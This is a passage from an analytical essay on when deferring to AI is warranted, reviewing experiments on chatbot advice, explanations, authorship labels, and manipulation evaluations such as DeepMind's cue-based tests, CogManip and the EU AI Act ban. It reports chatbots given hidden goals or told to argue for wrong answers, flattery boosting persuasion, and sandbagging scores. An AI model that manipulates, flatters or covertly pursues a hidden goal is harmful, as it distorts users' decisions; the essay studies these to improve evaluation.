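Researchers cannot tell whether people rely on AI appropriately just by counting how often they accept its answers. If someone accepts 90 per cent of the answers, the 10 per cent they reject could all be incorrect or all be correct.

A better method is to record each person's own answer, show her the AI's answer and then let her decide. Only the questions on which the two differ reveal anything about her reliance. For yes-or-no questions there are two measures:

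- The rate of following correct advice is the share of questions on which she switches to the AI's answer, out of those where she was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- The rate of rejecting wrong advice is the share on which she keeps her own answer, out of those where she was right at first and the AI was wrong.

In the example with easy and hard questions, 270 questions out of 1,000 are of the first kind and 70 are of the second. Four users would do as follows:

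| User | Follows correct advice | Rejects wrong advice | Right answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defers | 100% | 0% | 900 |
| Never defers | 0% | 100% | 700 |
| Defers only on easy questions | 87% | 80% | 920 |
| Tries to do so, but sorts only 80% of questions correctly | 72% | 68% | 872 |

The last user looks more discerning than the one who always defers, but gets fewer answers right because correct advice is much more common than wrong advice in this example. Averaging the two rates would therefore mislead. Researchers should report them separately, along with how often each kind of case came up and how serious each mistake would have been.

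The measures also describe results, not how well a person reasoned. Someone who follows a well-tested system may be acting sensibly even when it misleads her. Rates over many questions are better evidence of good reasoning than single answers, but a person can still do well by luck if the questions suit her habits.

### Opacity and the loss of skill

Hardwig's physicists relied on numbers they could not have produced themselves, but presumably someone in the collaboration could explain each one. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that opaque AI challenges the usual account of how scientists trust one another, because no human can fully grasp how some systems reach their results. One could answer that a system's reliability is what matters, and that researchers can measure it without understanding how the system works. Lange cites work by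 Durán and Jongsma that makes this argument about medical AI.

Deference is better justified on questions that resemble those used to test the system than on unusual ones. For example, a hospital might discover that its software had been judging scans partly by the type of scanner. That would explain why the software did well in trials, and it would also mean that the software could fail when the hospital bought a new machine. Opacity therefore does not make deference irrational in general, but it makes it harder to recognise the questions that the system may get wrong.

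People who always defer may also become worse at the task. Suppose the user's own accuracy falls from 70 to 60 per cent after years of accepting the AI's answers. She is now no better than the AI on the hard questions, so even if she recognises every hard question and answers it herself, she scores 90 per cent, the same as if she always deferred. Her agreement with the AI also becomes weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

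Lange argues that the total-evidence rule reduces this risk, since users have to stay competent enough to notice when one of the four conditions applies. But users could need this skill and still lose it while following the rule. If the conditions rarely apply, a doctor might go months without making a diagnosis of her own. Writing down her opinion before she sees the AI's would give her more practice but take more time. A patient who will ask about a rash only once in her life has little skill to lose.

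Deferring can also give people true beliefs without understanding. Zagzebski says nobody can acquire moral understanding from an authority's testimony alone, although other people can help. Jäger's definition makes authority relative to a goal, so a chatbot that solves equations perfectly may be an authority for an engineer who needs the answer but a poor one for a student who needs to learn the method.

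### Unwarranted deference and manipulated deference

A person's deference to an AI system is warranted if she has good enough grounds for expecting to do better by relying on it than by using the alternatives open to her. When she lacks those grounds, her deference is unwarranted, and the fault is in how she relies on the system. Her deference is manipulated when the fault is in how someone, or some process, got her to rely on it. Either fault can occur without the other:

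| | Warranted | Unwarranted |
|---|---|---|
| Not manipulated | A radiologist relies on software that her hospital has tested thoroughly on similar scans | A cook asks a recipe chatbot about drug doses, although it clearly warns users not to |
| Manipulated | A patient relies on a health chatbot because its maker has forged a convincing certificate from a regulator | An investor believes a chatbot that promises to double his money in a week, because its maker designed it to exploit his fear of missing out |

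The patient with the forged certificate resembles Levy's tourist, who followed a map that pranksters had altered. The patient sensibly relied on one of Goldman's criteria, and someone exploited it to deceive her. The chatbot might even be excellent, in which case the fraud would lead her to good advice. The cook, by contrast, is the only one at fault in his case.

The distinction between unwarranted and manipulated deference separates the patient's case from the radiologist's. The bypassing test cannot do this, just as it could not separate the fraud in the white coat from the honest pharmacist. The distinction does not settle exactly which ways of producing reliance are manipulative, and the rival definitions will disagree about some of them. But it keeps us from excusing a company that set out to mislead someone, as in the investor's case, just because he should have known better. It also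 keeps us from concluding that people were manipulated just because many of them follow a chatbot's wrong answers, as they do in some experiments.

A new user's trust in the confident chatbot's assured tone may be warranted, even if the company manipulated her into it by how it trained the chatbot. If she still relies on the tone after catching several confident mistakes, her deference is no longer warranted, but the company remains responsible for its part.

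## Whether people's trust in AI follows its reliability

Experiments can show whether users stop relying on a chatbot after catching its mistakes. The objection to the bypassing test is most convincing if people trust a source less when it becomes less reliable. If they trust reliable and unreliable sources equally, their trust looks more like a habit that anyone could exploit.

Even people who rely sensibly on a good source will sometimes believe wrong answers, so we learn more from how people treat an unreliable source when they have some way of finding out that it is unreliable.

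### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people seven puzzles with tempting wrong answers, like the bat-and-ball puzzle. Most participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, as often as they liked. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

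In the main part of the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a university laboratory, about a third of them without the chatbot. Those without it solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0 per cent when the chatbot had the right answer and 31.5 per cent when it had the wrong one. Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny.

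Their results contain several figures for how much people follow wrong answers, which differ because they measure different things:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 80% | How often people in the first experiment followed a wrong answer after consulting the chatbot |
| 73% | The same, across all three experiments |
| 58% | The same, for people who earned money for correct answers and found out after each puzzle whether they were right |
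| 42% | How often people in the first experiment followed a wrong answer, counting the puzzles on which they never consulted the chatbot |
| 14 points | How much less accurate people in the first experiment were when the chatbot was wrong than people without a chatbot |

People consulted the chatbot on only 52.8 per cent of the puzzles it would have got wrong, so the fourth figure is the first multiplied by 0.528 (0.798 × 0.528 ≈ 0.42).

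The 14-point fall is the best measure of how much harm the wrong answers did. People without a chatbot got 54 per cent of the puzzles wrong, presumably often by giving the same tempting answer. Someone who already thinks the ball costs 10 cents counts as having followed the chatbot when it gives that answer, even though it did not change their mind. Following a wrong answer also does not show that someone accepted it without scrutiny, since they may have read the explanation and found it convincing.

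The chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet people with access to it solved about 51 per cent of the puzzles on average, five points more than people without it. If q is the share of puzzles that the chatbot gets right, and people treat its answers as they did in the experiment, access makes no difference when:

0.710q + 0.315(1 − q) = 0.458

This gives a q of about 0.36, so people would benefit from a chatbot that was right more than 36 per cent of the time. With one that was right 95 per cent of the time, they would solve about 69 per cent of the problems. The threshold is low partly because a wrong answer does little harm when people would often have made the same mistake without the chatbot. It would be higher if the chatbot made mistakes that nobody makes unaided.

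These figures support an ecological reading of the results. The chatbots people use at home seldom get half of such puzzles wrong, so following them may be a good habit there. Because the errors were planted, the experiment is a poor guide to how often chatbots mislead people by accident, but a better one to what could happen if a company wanted its chatbot to mislead people about a few selected questions.

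The results on confidence are harder to reconcile with the ecological reading. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 per cent on average, and people without it at 65 per cent, so confidence rose by more than twice as much as accuracy. Confidence was not significantly lower among those who happened to receive more wrong answers. In the third experiment, which asked about confidence after each puzzle, people were about equally confident whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Anyone can check an answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle by adding two numbers, so trusting the chatbot here is different from trusting a pharmacist about a dose.

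The third experiment also tested whether money and feedback helped people judge the chatbot's answers. Roughly half of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a chance in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They followed 58 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers and 92 per cent of its right ones, compared with 80 and 88 per cent in the other group. They were therefore better at telling good answers from bad, rather than just less trusting. People who respond to reasons should behave this way, although these participants still followed most of the wrong answers. Because the same people received both the money and the feedback, the experiment cannot show which of the two helped.

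Time pressure had a less clear effect. In the second experiment, with 485 people, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle made participants less accurate. One analysis found no reliable sign that the limit made them less selective about the chatbot's advice, but another found that people under time pressure were less likely to reject a wrong answer and find the right one.

### What people learn from an adviser's record

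Shaw and Nave varied whether each answer was right, but not how reliable the chatbot was overall. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied the adviser's overall reliability in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In four experiments, participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer.

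In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, always wrong, or right half the time, though only the first two experiments included all three kinds of adviser. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to the adviser's answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others did not.

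The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, used a fifth question that the participant had been unsure about. The third, with 420 students, used the question on which she had been most confidently correct, so the adviser was always arguing for a false answer. It also included a version in which the adviser gave only a one-line hint stating its answer. The shares of participants who switched were:

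| Fifth question and form of advice | Feedback | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, conversation | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure, conversation | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confidently correct, conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confidently correct, conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Confidently correct, hint only | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Confidently correct, hint only | No | 19% | 16% |

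When people received feedback, they trusted an adviser with a bad record much less than one with a good record, but without feedback the record made no significant difference to their trust.

The 61 per cent in the first row could reflect a reasonable judgement rather than gullibility, even though these participants had just seen the adviser fail four times out of four. They were also unsure of their own answers. Their average confidence was 21 per cent on a scale where zero means a pure guess, which corresponds to about a 60 per cent chance of being right. Suppose a participant's earlier experience of chatbots is equivalent to seeing one answer nine out of ten questions correctly. If the adviser then gets four questions wrong, the combined record is 9 out of 14, or 64 per cent, which is still slightly better than the participant's own 60 per cent.

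She could also reason that a source that is right nine times in ten, and whose errors are independent, will make four errors in a row only once in 10,000 times. She might then conclude that this adviser was unlike the chatbots she knew, and stop relying on her experience of them. An adviser that is always wrong about two-option questions is as useful as one that is always right, because one can choose the other option. On average, participants in the first experiment were far from treating it this way.

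They were also unsure why the adviser kept failing. On seven-point scales, they rated the possibility that it had made errors 5.7 on average, and the possibility that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers 5.9. People can evidently learn from feedback that a source is unreliable without learning whether someone is using it to manipulate them.

### Noticing errors without losing trust

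Nobody told the participants without feedback that the adviser was wrong, so they resemble Levy's tourist, who had no reason to doubt the map. Their trust did not seem to follow reliability at all, but on this reading the fault lies in an environment where people can't see their mistakes. Jones and colleagues point out that such environments are common. People often ask chatbots about things they don't already know, and the results of financial or dietary advice may arrive late, depend on many other causes or never become clear.

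However, the participants did have some evidence of the adviser's reliability. In the third experiment, during the first four conversations without feedback, the adviser persuaded 81 per cent of those who disagreed with it when it argued for a true answer, but only 48 per cent when it argued for a false one. In the second experiment, participants judged that the adviser that was always right had made fewer mistakes than the one that was always wrong, yet they followed the two equally often in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answers, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

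This caution was more reasonable than the participants could have known. Because the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult questions, 45 per cent of the answers people gave with at least 90 per cent confidence across the experiments were wrong. An adviser that contradicted a confident answer was therefore right nearly half the time. But the participants' behaviour was inconsistent with their own confidence. A participant who was 93 per cent sure of an answer, and remained as sure after the adviser contradicted it, should have concluded that the adviser had probably made a mistake and trusted it less afterwards.

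This finding is the hardest of these to reconcile with the ecological reading, because people seem to have had relevant information and not used it. But it may not hold everywhere, since the participants in the first three experiments were students at one American university, had no financial reason to be accurate, and held only five short conversations in a single session. Someone who uses the same chatbot for months, on a subject she knows well, has more opportunity to notice a pattern.

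### Hints, conversations and human advisers

A one-line hint contains no argument, so it is close to a pure cue. The students who received hints and feedback were learning how reliable the cue was, much as people learn which features of a city go with its size. If people adjust their trust to a hint's track record as much as to a conversational adviser's, conversation may not create a special kind of trust.

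Whether a good record helps an adviser more in conversation than with hints depends partly on how one measures the difference. A good record raised the adviser's success by 46 percentage points in conversation and only 19 with hints, but far fewer people followed hints to begin with. It multiplied the odds that a participant would switch by about eight in conversation and five with hints. On the measure that Jones and colleagues had chosen in advance, these effects did not differ significantly. On a secondary measure, the change in participants' confidence, the effect was larger in conversation, though only just significantly. Jones and colleagues conclude that the results are consistent with people simply learning how valid a cue is, while conversation separately makes any adviser more persuasive.

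This fits the ecological account of how people learn, but the extra persuasiveness of conversation fits it less well. Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times persuaded 16 per cent of participants to accept a false answer when it gave a hint, and 48 per cent when it conversed with them. Conversation gave people arguments to consider, as a defender of the bypassing test would want, but it also made them more likely to give up a correct answer.

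Combining the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that when participants were 90 per cent confident in their original answer, a language model arguing for the truth had an advantage of about 17 percentage points over one arguing for a falsehood. When participants were 50 per cent confident, the advantage was only about one point. So people were least able to tell good arguments from bad on the questions where they would be most likely to want advice.

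The fourth experiment compared a newer language model, GPT-5, with human advisers, and gave everyone feedback. Of its 386 participants, 263 had to decide whether to accept the advice. Nobody told them which kind of adviser they had, but 94 per cent of those who talked to the model guessed correctly. Across all conversations, 83 per cent of participants came to agree with the model, compared with 65 per cent for the human advisers. Among those who began the first conversation disagreeing with their adviser, the figures were 83 and 50 per cent. Trust in the model was thus high before it had any record, and Jones and colleagues found little evidence that a good record raised it much further.

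The model's record mattered more than the human advisers' did. In the fifth conversation, 90 per cent of participants followed a model that had always been right, and 55 per cent followed one that had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51 and 45 per cent, which is not a significant difference. One would expect the opposite if people trusted machines blindly and judged other people carefully.

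One possible explanation is that people expect a machine to behave more consistently than a person, so they treat its past behaviour as a better guide to its future behaviour. Another is that the human advisers often defended correct answers badly, making false statements in 35 per cent of the conversations in which they argued for the truth, compared with 5 per cent for the model. If participants noticed this, they may have given the human advisers less credit for being right. Under either explanation, the participants' behaviour would be fairly sensible.

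High initial trust is not necessarily a mistake, since on several accounts of testimony people are entitled to believe a speaker until they find a reason not to. But that default is safe only if they encounter such reasons and act on them, and the experiments without feedback suggest that they often don't.

### Explanations that persuade

Chatbots often explain their answers, and some show a version of the reasoning that came before the answer. An explanation should help people judge an answer they could not have worked out themselves. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether explanations do this, using hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

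They recruited people who had finished high school, and who would therefore understand the subjects but could seldom solve the problems. Each participant saw eight problems with an AI system's answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer that they correctly judged to be right or wrong. There were five groups of 25 people:

| What the group saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
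|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that displayed reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. The table only partly supports this. Seeing the full reasoning made people much more willing to accept right answers and no more willing to accept wrong ones, which is an improvement. The researchers measured false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. That share was highest, at 47 per cent, in the group that saw no explanation, and lowest, at 41 per cent, in the group that saw arguments on both sides.

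The groups were also small. Each percentage in the table comes from about 100 judgements, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of at least 7 points. The increase from 54 to 58 per cent and the fall from 54 to 47 could both easily be due to chance.

The results were more worrying when Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them see how the AI reached its answer. People said yes most often, 83 per cent of the time, about the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards to defend the first model's answer. They said yes only 57 per cent of the time about the reasoning the first model had generated before answering. When they did find that reasoning helpful, they accepted about 89 per cent of the right answers and 84 per cent of the wrong ones, judging from the published figures. This fits Nguyen's suggestion that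 people stop inquiring once a subject feels clear. That feeling is difficult to defend as a reliable shortcut, because here it was almost no guide to whether the answer was right.

Palod and colleagues also cite Steyvers and colleagues (2025), who found that people overestimate how accurate language models are when they see the models' default explanations. This finding can also be read ecologically. People who can explain an answer fluently usually know the subject, so readers have learned to treat fluent explanation as a sign of knowledge. They have had much less time to learn how reliable that sign is for chatbots.

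Lack and colleagues suggest why displayed reasoning might have this effect. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence", or a label saying the system is "reflecting", make software resemble something that thinks. In their view, this makes it seem like something people could hand a judgement over to, and people do so if they also believe it is more capable than they are. The resemblance alone does not make people defer, they argue, since everyone knows many thinking beings whose advice they would ignore.

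This argument is conceptual rather than experimental, though Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1 per cent of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to check the source. People may trust the summaries too much, or they may not think a trivial question is worth the time. Lack and colleagues also recommend discouraging the practice of asking models to give users reasons for their answers. The results for full reasoning and two-sided arguments count against such a broad rule, because people shown either one judged answers somewhat more accurately than people shown no explanation.

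To isolate the effect of an explanation's presence, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, asked judges to estimate the error in forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. Some judges saw an explanation of the forecast, others saw one written for a different week, and others saw none. Accuracy was 48, 46 and 45 per cent respectively, with no significant differences. Average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.95, 3.90 and 3.81. The irrelevant explanation thus appeared to raise confidence nearly as much as the relevant one, although its effect just missed statistical significance.

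In another test, the researchers corrupted the data behind some forecasts. The judges recognised 30 per cent of these forecasts as unreliable when they saw no explanation, but only 15 per cent when they saw one.

But these judges were language models, so the study is at most a reason to run the same tests on human readers. It applies more directly to users who ask one chatbot to check another's work, since a fluent explanation may mislead the second chatbot too.

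Flattery is a clearer example of a feature that carries no information about whether an answer is right. Jones and colleagues classified the advisers' behaviour in 3,563 conversations and looked for what predicted success. Participants who had disagreed with a language model had about two and a half times the odds of ending up on its side if its first message flattered them, even after the researchers controlled for how the participant had opened the conversation. Appeals to authority did not help. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may partly be a sign of a conversation that was already going well. If flattery does cause people to agree, its effect is hard to defend on the ecological reading, because an adviser can praise someone just as easily when the advice is bad as when it is good.

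Flattery also varies by model. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 flattered people in 40 per cent of conversations and GPT-5 in 8 per cent. People may also be harder to persuade on other subjects. Jones and colleagues note that comparable studies, including Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), usually find that people's views move by 5 to 15 percentage points, while confidence moved by as much as 48 points in their own first two experiments. They suggest that people may give way more easily on factual puzzles than on political or moral questions, which they care about more.

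### Labels that say who wrote an argument

Whether an argument is logical depends on what it says, so a label naming its author should make little difference to someone who can read the argument. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) tested this with 505 people in the United States. After a short introduction to logical fallacies, each participant rated the logic of 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a fallacy such as a hasty generalisation or an appeal to tradition. People had written all the comments with help from AI, but participants saw the same kinds of comments under one of four labels or with no label.

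| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| Written by AI | 2.53 |
| Written by AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Written by a human | 3.35 |
| Written by a human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

Sound comments received an average rating of 3.84, and the label made little difference. Without a label, people rated sound comments about 1.4 points higher than fallacious ones. When they believed a human had written the comments, the gap shrank to about half a point. The result was the same among participants who correctly remembered which label they had seen.

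The AI label gave bad arguments no noticeable advantage over having no label, while the human label gave them a large one, which doesn't fit the common worry that people trust anything a machine produces. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, by contrast, people followed a language model more readily than a person. But the tasks were very different. Participants in those experiments discussed factual puzzles with an adviser that could reply, and nobody had told them whether it was human. Nahar and colleagues observe that earlier research on labels is also mixed, with readers often rating AI lower in news and creative writing but sometimes preferring it in decision-making.

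The label seems to have led people to search less carefully for flaws, which counts against the ecological view. They finished about three minutes sooner, on average, when the comments were labelled as written by a human, alone or with AI assistance. A defender of the ecological view might reply that the label is higher-order evidence, since someone who finds an argument hard to judge can sensibly take its author into account. But if people had used the label as evidence of quality, they should have rated sound comments more highly too, and the scale left room for that.

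Another possible explanation is that readers interpret other people's arguments more charitably. One of the comments was that fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, so people should keep to the tradition. Taken literally, this is a fallacious appeal to tradition. Coming from a person, it might be a clumsy way of saying that the custom has worked, and it is sensible for a reader to supply that missing premise, as people do in conversation. A language model has no experience of living among snakes, so readers may see less reason to supply the premise. The results for mixed authorship fit this explanation, because participants took "human with AI assistance" to mean a person's ideas that AI had polished, and "AI with human assistance" to mean the reverse.

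The experiment cannot show whether participants were being charitable or careless, because each of them saw only one label and never learned which comments were fallacious. Researchers could show each participant some comments labelled as human and others labelled as AI, put most of the fallacies under the human label, and tell participants after each comment whether they had judged it correctly. If participants then became more critical of comments with the human label, they would be treating it as a cue whose validity they could learn. If they kept excusing the same fallacies, it would be much harder to describe their trust in the label as a response to evidence.

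## What the objection changes in tests and laws on AI manipulation

AI companies already test their models for manipulation, and the European Union bans some manipulative systems. These tests and bans need a working definition now, before psychologists have worked out which cues people use sensibly. The definitions in use rely heavily on the idea that manipulators exploit shortcuts or bypass reasoning.

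### How Google DeepMind measures manipulation

Google DeepMind's evaluation separates how often a model tries to manipulate people from how much it changes what they think and do. To measure the attempts, Akbulut and colleagues look for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. They took the cues from El-Sayed and Brown's *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024). An AI judge marks each response that contains at least one cue.

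To measure the effects, they ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The topics were public policies, a choice between two invented investment funds and a choice between two invented food supplements. Participants rated their view from 0 to 100, learned about the topic and rated their view again. They then decided whether to act on it, for example by giving up part of a bonus. They learned about the topic in one of three ways:

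- Some talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as promoting the riskier fund, and instructions to use manipulative cues.
- Some talked to a model that had a hidden goal but no instructions to use the cues. The researchers told this model not to deceive anyone.
- The rest read cards that favoured one side.

In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of the model's responses contained a cue when the researchers asked for cues, and 8.8 per cent did when they didn't. But the extra cues seldom made the model more influential. On policy, both versions of the model changed people's views more than the cards did, and they did not differ significantly from each other. On investments, both did better than the cards, and the version told to use cues did better than the other only at strengthening views people already held. On supplements, the version told to use cues reversed more people's views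 than the cards did, while the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening views.

Participants were less likely to adopt the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it maligned a group or made them doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations. For instance, the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

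The objection to the bypassing test raises two problems for the count. First, some cues can be good reasons. Two of the eight cues are false by definition, but an appeal to fear can be legitimate. One of the cards for British participants warned that live facial recognition had led to innocent people being jailed. Anyone who learns this may be afraid, and if it is true, the fear is reasonable. If a chatbot made the same point, the judge would have to decide whether it was manipulating people or informing them.

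Second, the count misses manipulation that uses none of the cues. Much like the one-sided chatbot, the model with a hidden goal and no instructions to use cues argued for a side that the researchers had picked in advance, though people came to it to learn about a policy. More than 91 per cent of its responses contained no cue, yet on policy it was about as influential as the model that used cues freely.

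Measuring changes in belief does not solve this because, as Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge, ordinary persuasion can also change beliefs. The cards were one-sided too, so the comparison shows what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. It does not show how far people's views ended up from those they would have formed with balanced information.

### True and false cues in CogManip

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer list of tactics. It defines manipulation as covert influence that interferes with, overrides or bypasses rational deliberation, and it scores 15 strategies, including Authority Faking, False Urgency, Emotional Blackmail and two kinds of sycophancy. Thirteen models each held 1,000 short conversations with GPT-4o, which played a user with a particular personality and problem. GPT-4o also scored each conversation, from 0 to 10 for each strategy. The four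 models that averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150 were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2.

Suppose a chatbot tells a man with high blood pressure to eat less salt because cardiologists recommend it. If cardiologists do recommend it, he has a good reason to eat less salt, even if he never learns why they recommend it. If the chatbot made the recommendation up, it has acted much like the seller who copies the seal. The same is true of urgency, since a student whose scholarship application closes at midnight needs someone to hurry her, but a shopper doesn't if the midnight deadline is invented.

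The names Authority Faking and False Urgency suggest that only false claims of authority or urgency should count. But a judge then has to know whether a claim is false, which it cannot tell from the chatbot's tone. In an invented scenario, there may be no fact to check, such as when nobody specified the end date of a sale. Yue and colleagues also let the judge read the model's reasoning, which helps if the model wrote there that it would make up a deadline.

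A true cue can still manipulate people. A shop may truthfully advertise that its sale ends at midnight, then start an identical one the next morning. Whether the emotion is real also makes little difference in emotional blackmail. A sulking relative may be as upset as he seems and still be manipulating his family.

There are also signs that cautious responses sometimes get scored as manipulative. When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its scores for encouraging dependency and emotional blackmail fell by 1.41 and 1.03 points. But its scores for four other strategies rose, including obfuscation and "strategic sandbagging", in which a model holds back. Yue and colleagues suggest that the model may simply have been expressing itself more carefully. Across all the models, higher sandbagging scores were associated with more independent judgement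 in simulated users, whereas total scores had a correlation of −0.89 with independence. The simulated users were all the same language model, so this is weak evidence about people.

### What the EU's ban requires

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. In its guidelines, the European Commission lists four conditions, all of which must hold:

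1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide as they otherwise would not have.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

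The technique must also have a plausible causal link to the harm through the distortion. The Commission wants regulators to interpret the ban narrowly, partly because fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

**Technique.** Nobody has to intend the manipulation. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques during training because people rate it higher for using them. The confident chatbot might therefore qualify. But the Commission would usually excuse a chatbot that gives false information incidentally, if its provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept it away from sensitive uses such as health. Even if the chatbot's errors are incidental, its assured tone is not, because users' approval during training produced it.

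**Distortion.** According to the Commission, an informed decision requires understanding the options and their risks and benefits. Few patients have that understanding when they follow their pharmacist's advice. But the ban applies only to techniques that impair people's *ability* to decide, and an honest pharmacist does not impair it. The Commission also recommends looking to EU consumer law, under which the Court of Justice has held that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts people's decisions. The court has also accepted that an average consumer may have cognitive biases, so the law does not assume that people normally deliberate about everything.

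The main kinds of harm are physical, psychological, and financial or economic. Regulators should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The one-sided chatbot is hard to fit into these categories because someone who votes for the wrong candidate has not obviously suffered any of these harms, although the Commission says that broader harms to society can sometimes compound them.

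The Commission's guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions as well as reason but must be open about its aims and give accurate information. The Commission comes close to conceding the objection when it says that an app that teaches a foreign language by subliminal techniques is not manipulative if its users understand this and freely agree to it. These techniques bypass deliberation as much as a secret message would, so the users' consent must be what makes the app non-manipulative.

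The Commission also asks who benefits and whether the system complies with other laws. These considerations can conflict. For example, a chatbot that secretly used subliminal messages to help people stop smoking would benefit them without their consent. The Commission says a similar chatbot falls outside the ban because it is unlikely to do significant harm, but this doesn't settle whether the chatbot manipulates people.

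The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the conditions set a high threshold and include some highly subjective elements. The Commission acknowledged in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) that the guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Legislators amended Article 5 in July 2026 but left the ban on manipulation as it was. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added prohibitions on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says these prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026 and are not covered by the 2025 guidelines.

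### Comparing a cue's influence with its validity

Neither test asks directly whether people have good reason to respond to a cue as they do. An evaluator could find out by comparing how strongly the cue moves people with how well it predicts that an answer is right. For a chatbot's tone, this requires two figures:

influence = average probability people give to assured answers − average probability they give to the same answers with hedged wording

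validity = share of the chatbot's assured answers that are right − share of its hedged answers that are right

Researchers would measure influence by assigning the wording at random, and validity by checking the accuracy of answers the chatbot gives in normal use. Suppose people think an answer is 85 per cent likely to be right when it sounds assured and 60 per cent likely when it sounds hedged, but the chatbot is right 82 per cent of the time when it sounds assured and 78 per cent when it sounds hedged. The tone has an influence of 25 points and a validity of 4, so people give it far too much weight.

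The result depends on which questions the researchers choose, since a tone that is informative in answers about geography may not be in answers about medicine. The comparison also fails to detect people who use a fake cue to persuade others of something true. For example, an actor in a white coat who makes only accurate health claims would pass.

### Asking whether it would have worked for a falsehood

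Another test is whether the influence would have worked equally well if the conclusion had been false. Researchers who use this test have to consider what the source chooses to say as well as how people respond. If they considered only the response, all trust in experts would fail the test. A patient who believes her pharmacist would believe him just as readily if he were wrong, but an honest pharmacist would seldom recommend the wrong tablets.

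Suppose the pharmacist recommends some tablets 99 per cent of the time when they would help and 1 per cent of the time when they would not, and his patient believes 95 per cent of what he tells her. If she would not otherwise think of taking the tablets, the probability that she comes to believe in them is:

- 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.94 if they would help;
- 0.01 × 0.95 ≈ 0.01 if they would not.

A fraud who recommends the tablets to everyone produces the belief 95 per cent of the time in both cases.

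Evaluators could test a chatbot in the same way by changing the facts. For example, they could swap the fees and past returns of two invented funds and see whether the chatbot changes its recommendation. A model instructed to promote one fund would keep recommending it, so this test could detect the hidden goals in the DeepMind experiments even when the model used none of the eight cues.

The test works poorly where people don't agree on the right answer, as with many policies and most elections. Evaluators can still check whether a chatbot mentions the strongest facts on each side, but someone has to decide which facts those are. A sincere adviser who knows nothing would also fail the test, because he would do as badly as the fraud. Gorin's James, who gave his cousin the best arguments he could find, would pass if those arguments were sound and he would not have given bad ones.

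### Telling people afterwards

Researchers could also tell people how a chatbot influenced them and ask whether they stand by the result. The patient would probably keep to her dose after learning that she had relied on the pharmacist's training, but not after learning that the man in the white coat had no training. Akbulut and colleagues explained their experiments to participants at the end, so a similar study could ask the question then with little extra work.

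The closest evidence comes from a study of disclosure during a conversation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes an interface that labels manipulative tactics as they appear and explains the incentives they may serve. In an experiment, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Those who saw the labels moved 78 per cent less towards that objective than those who did not.

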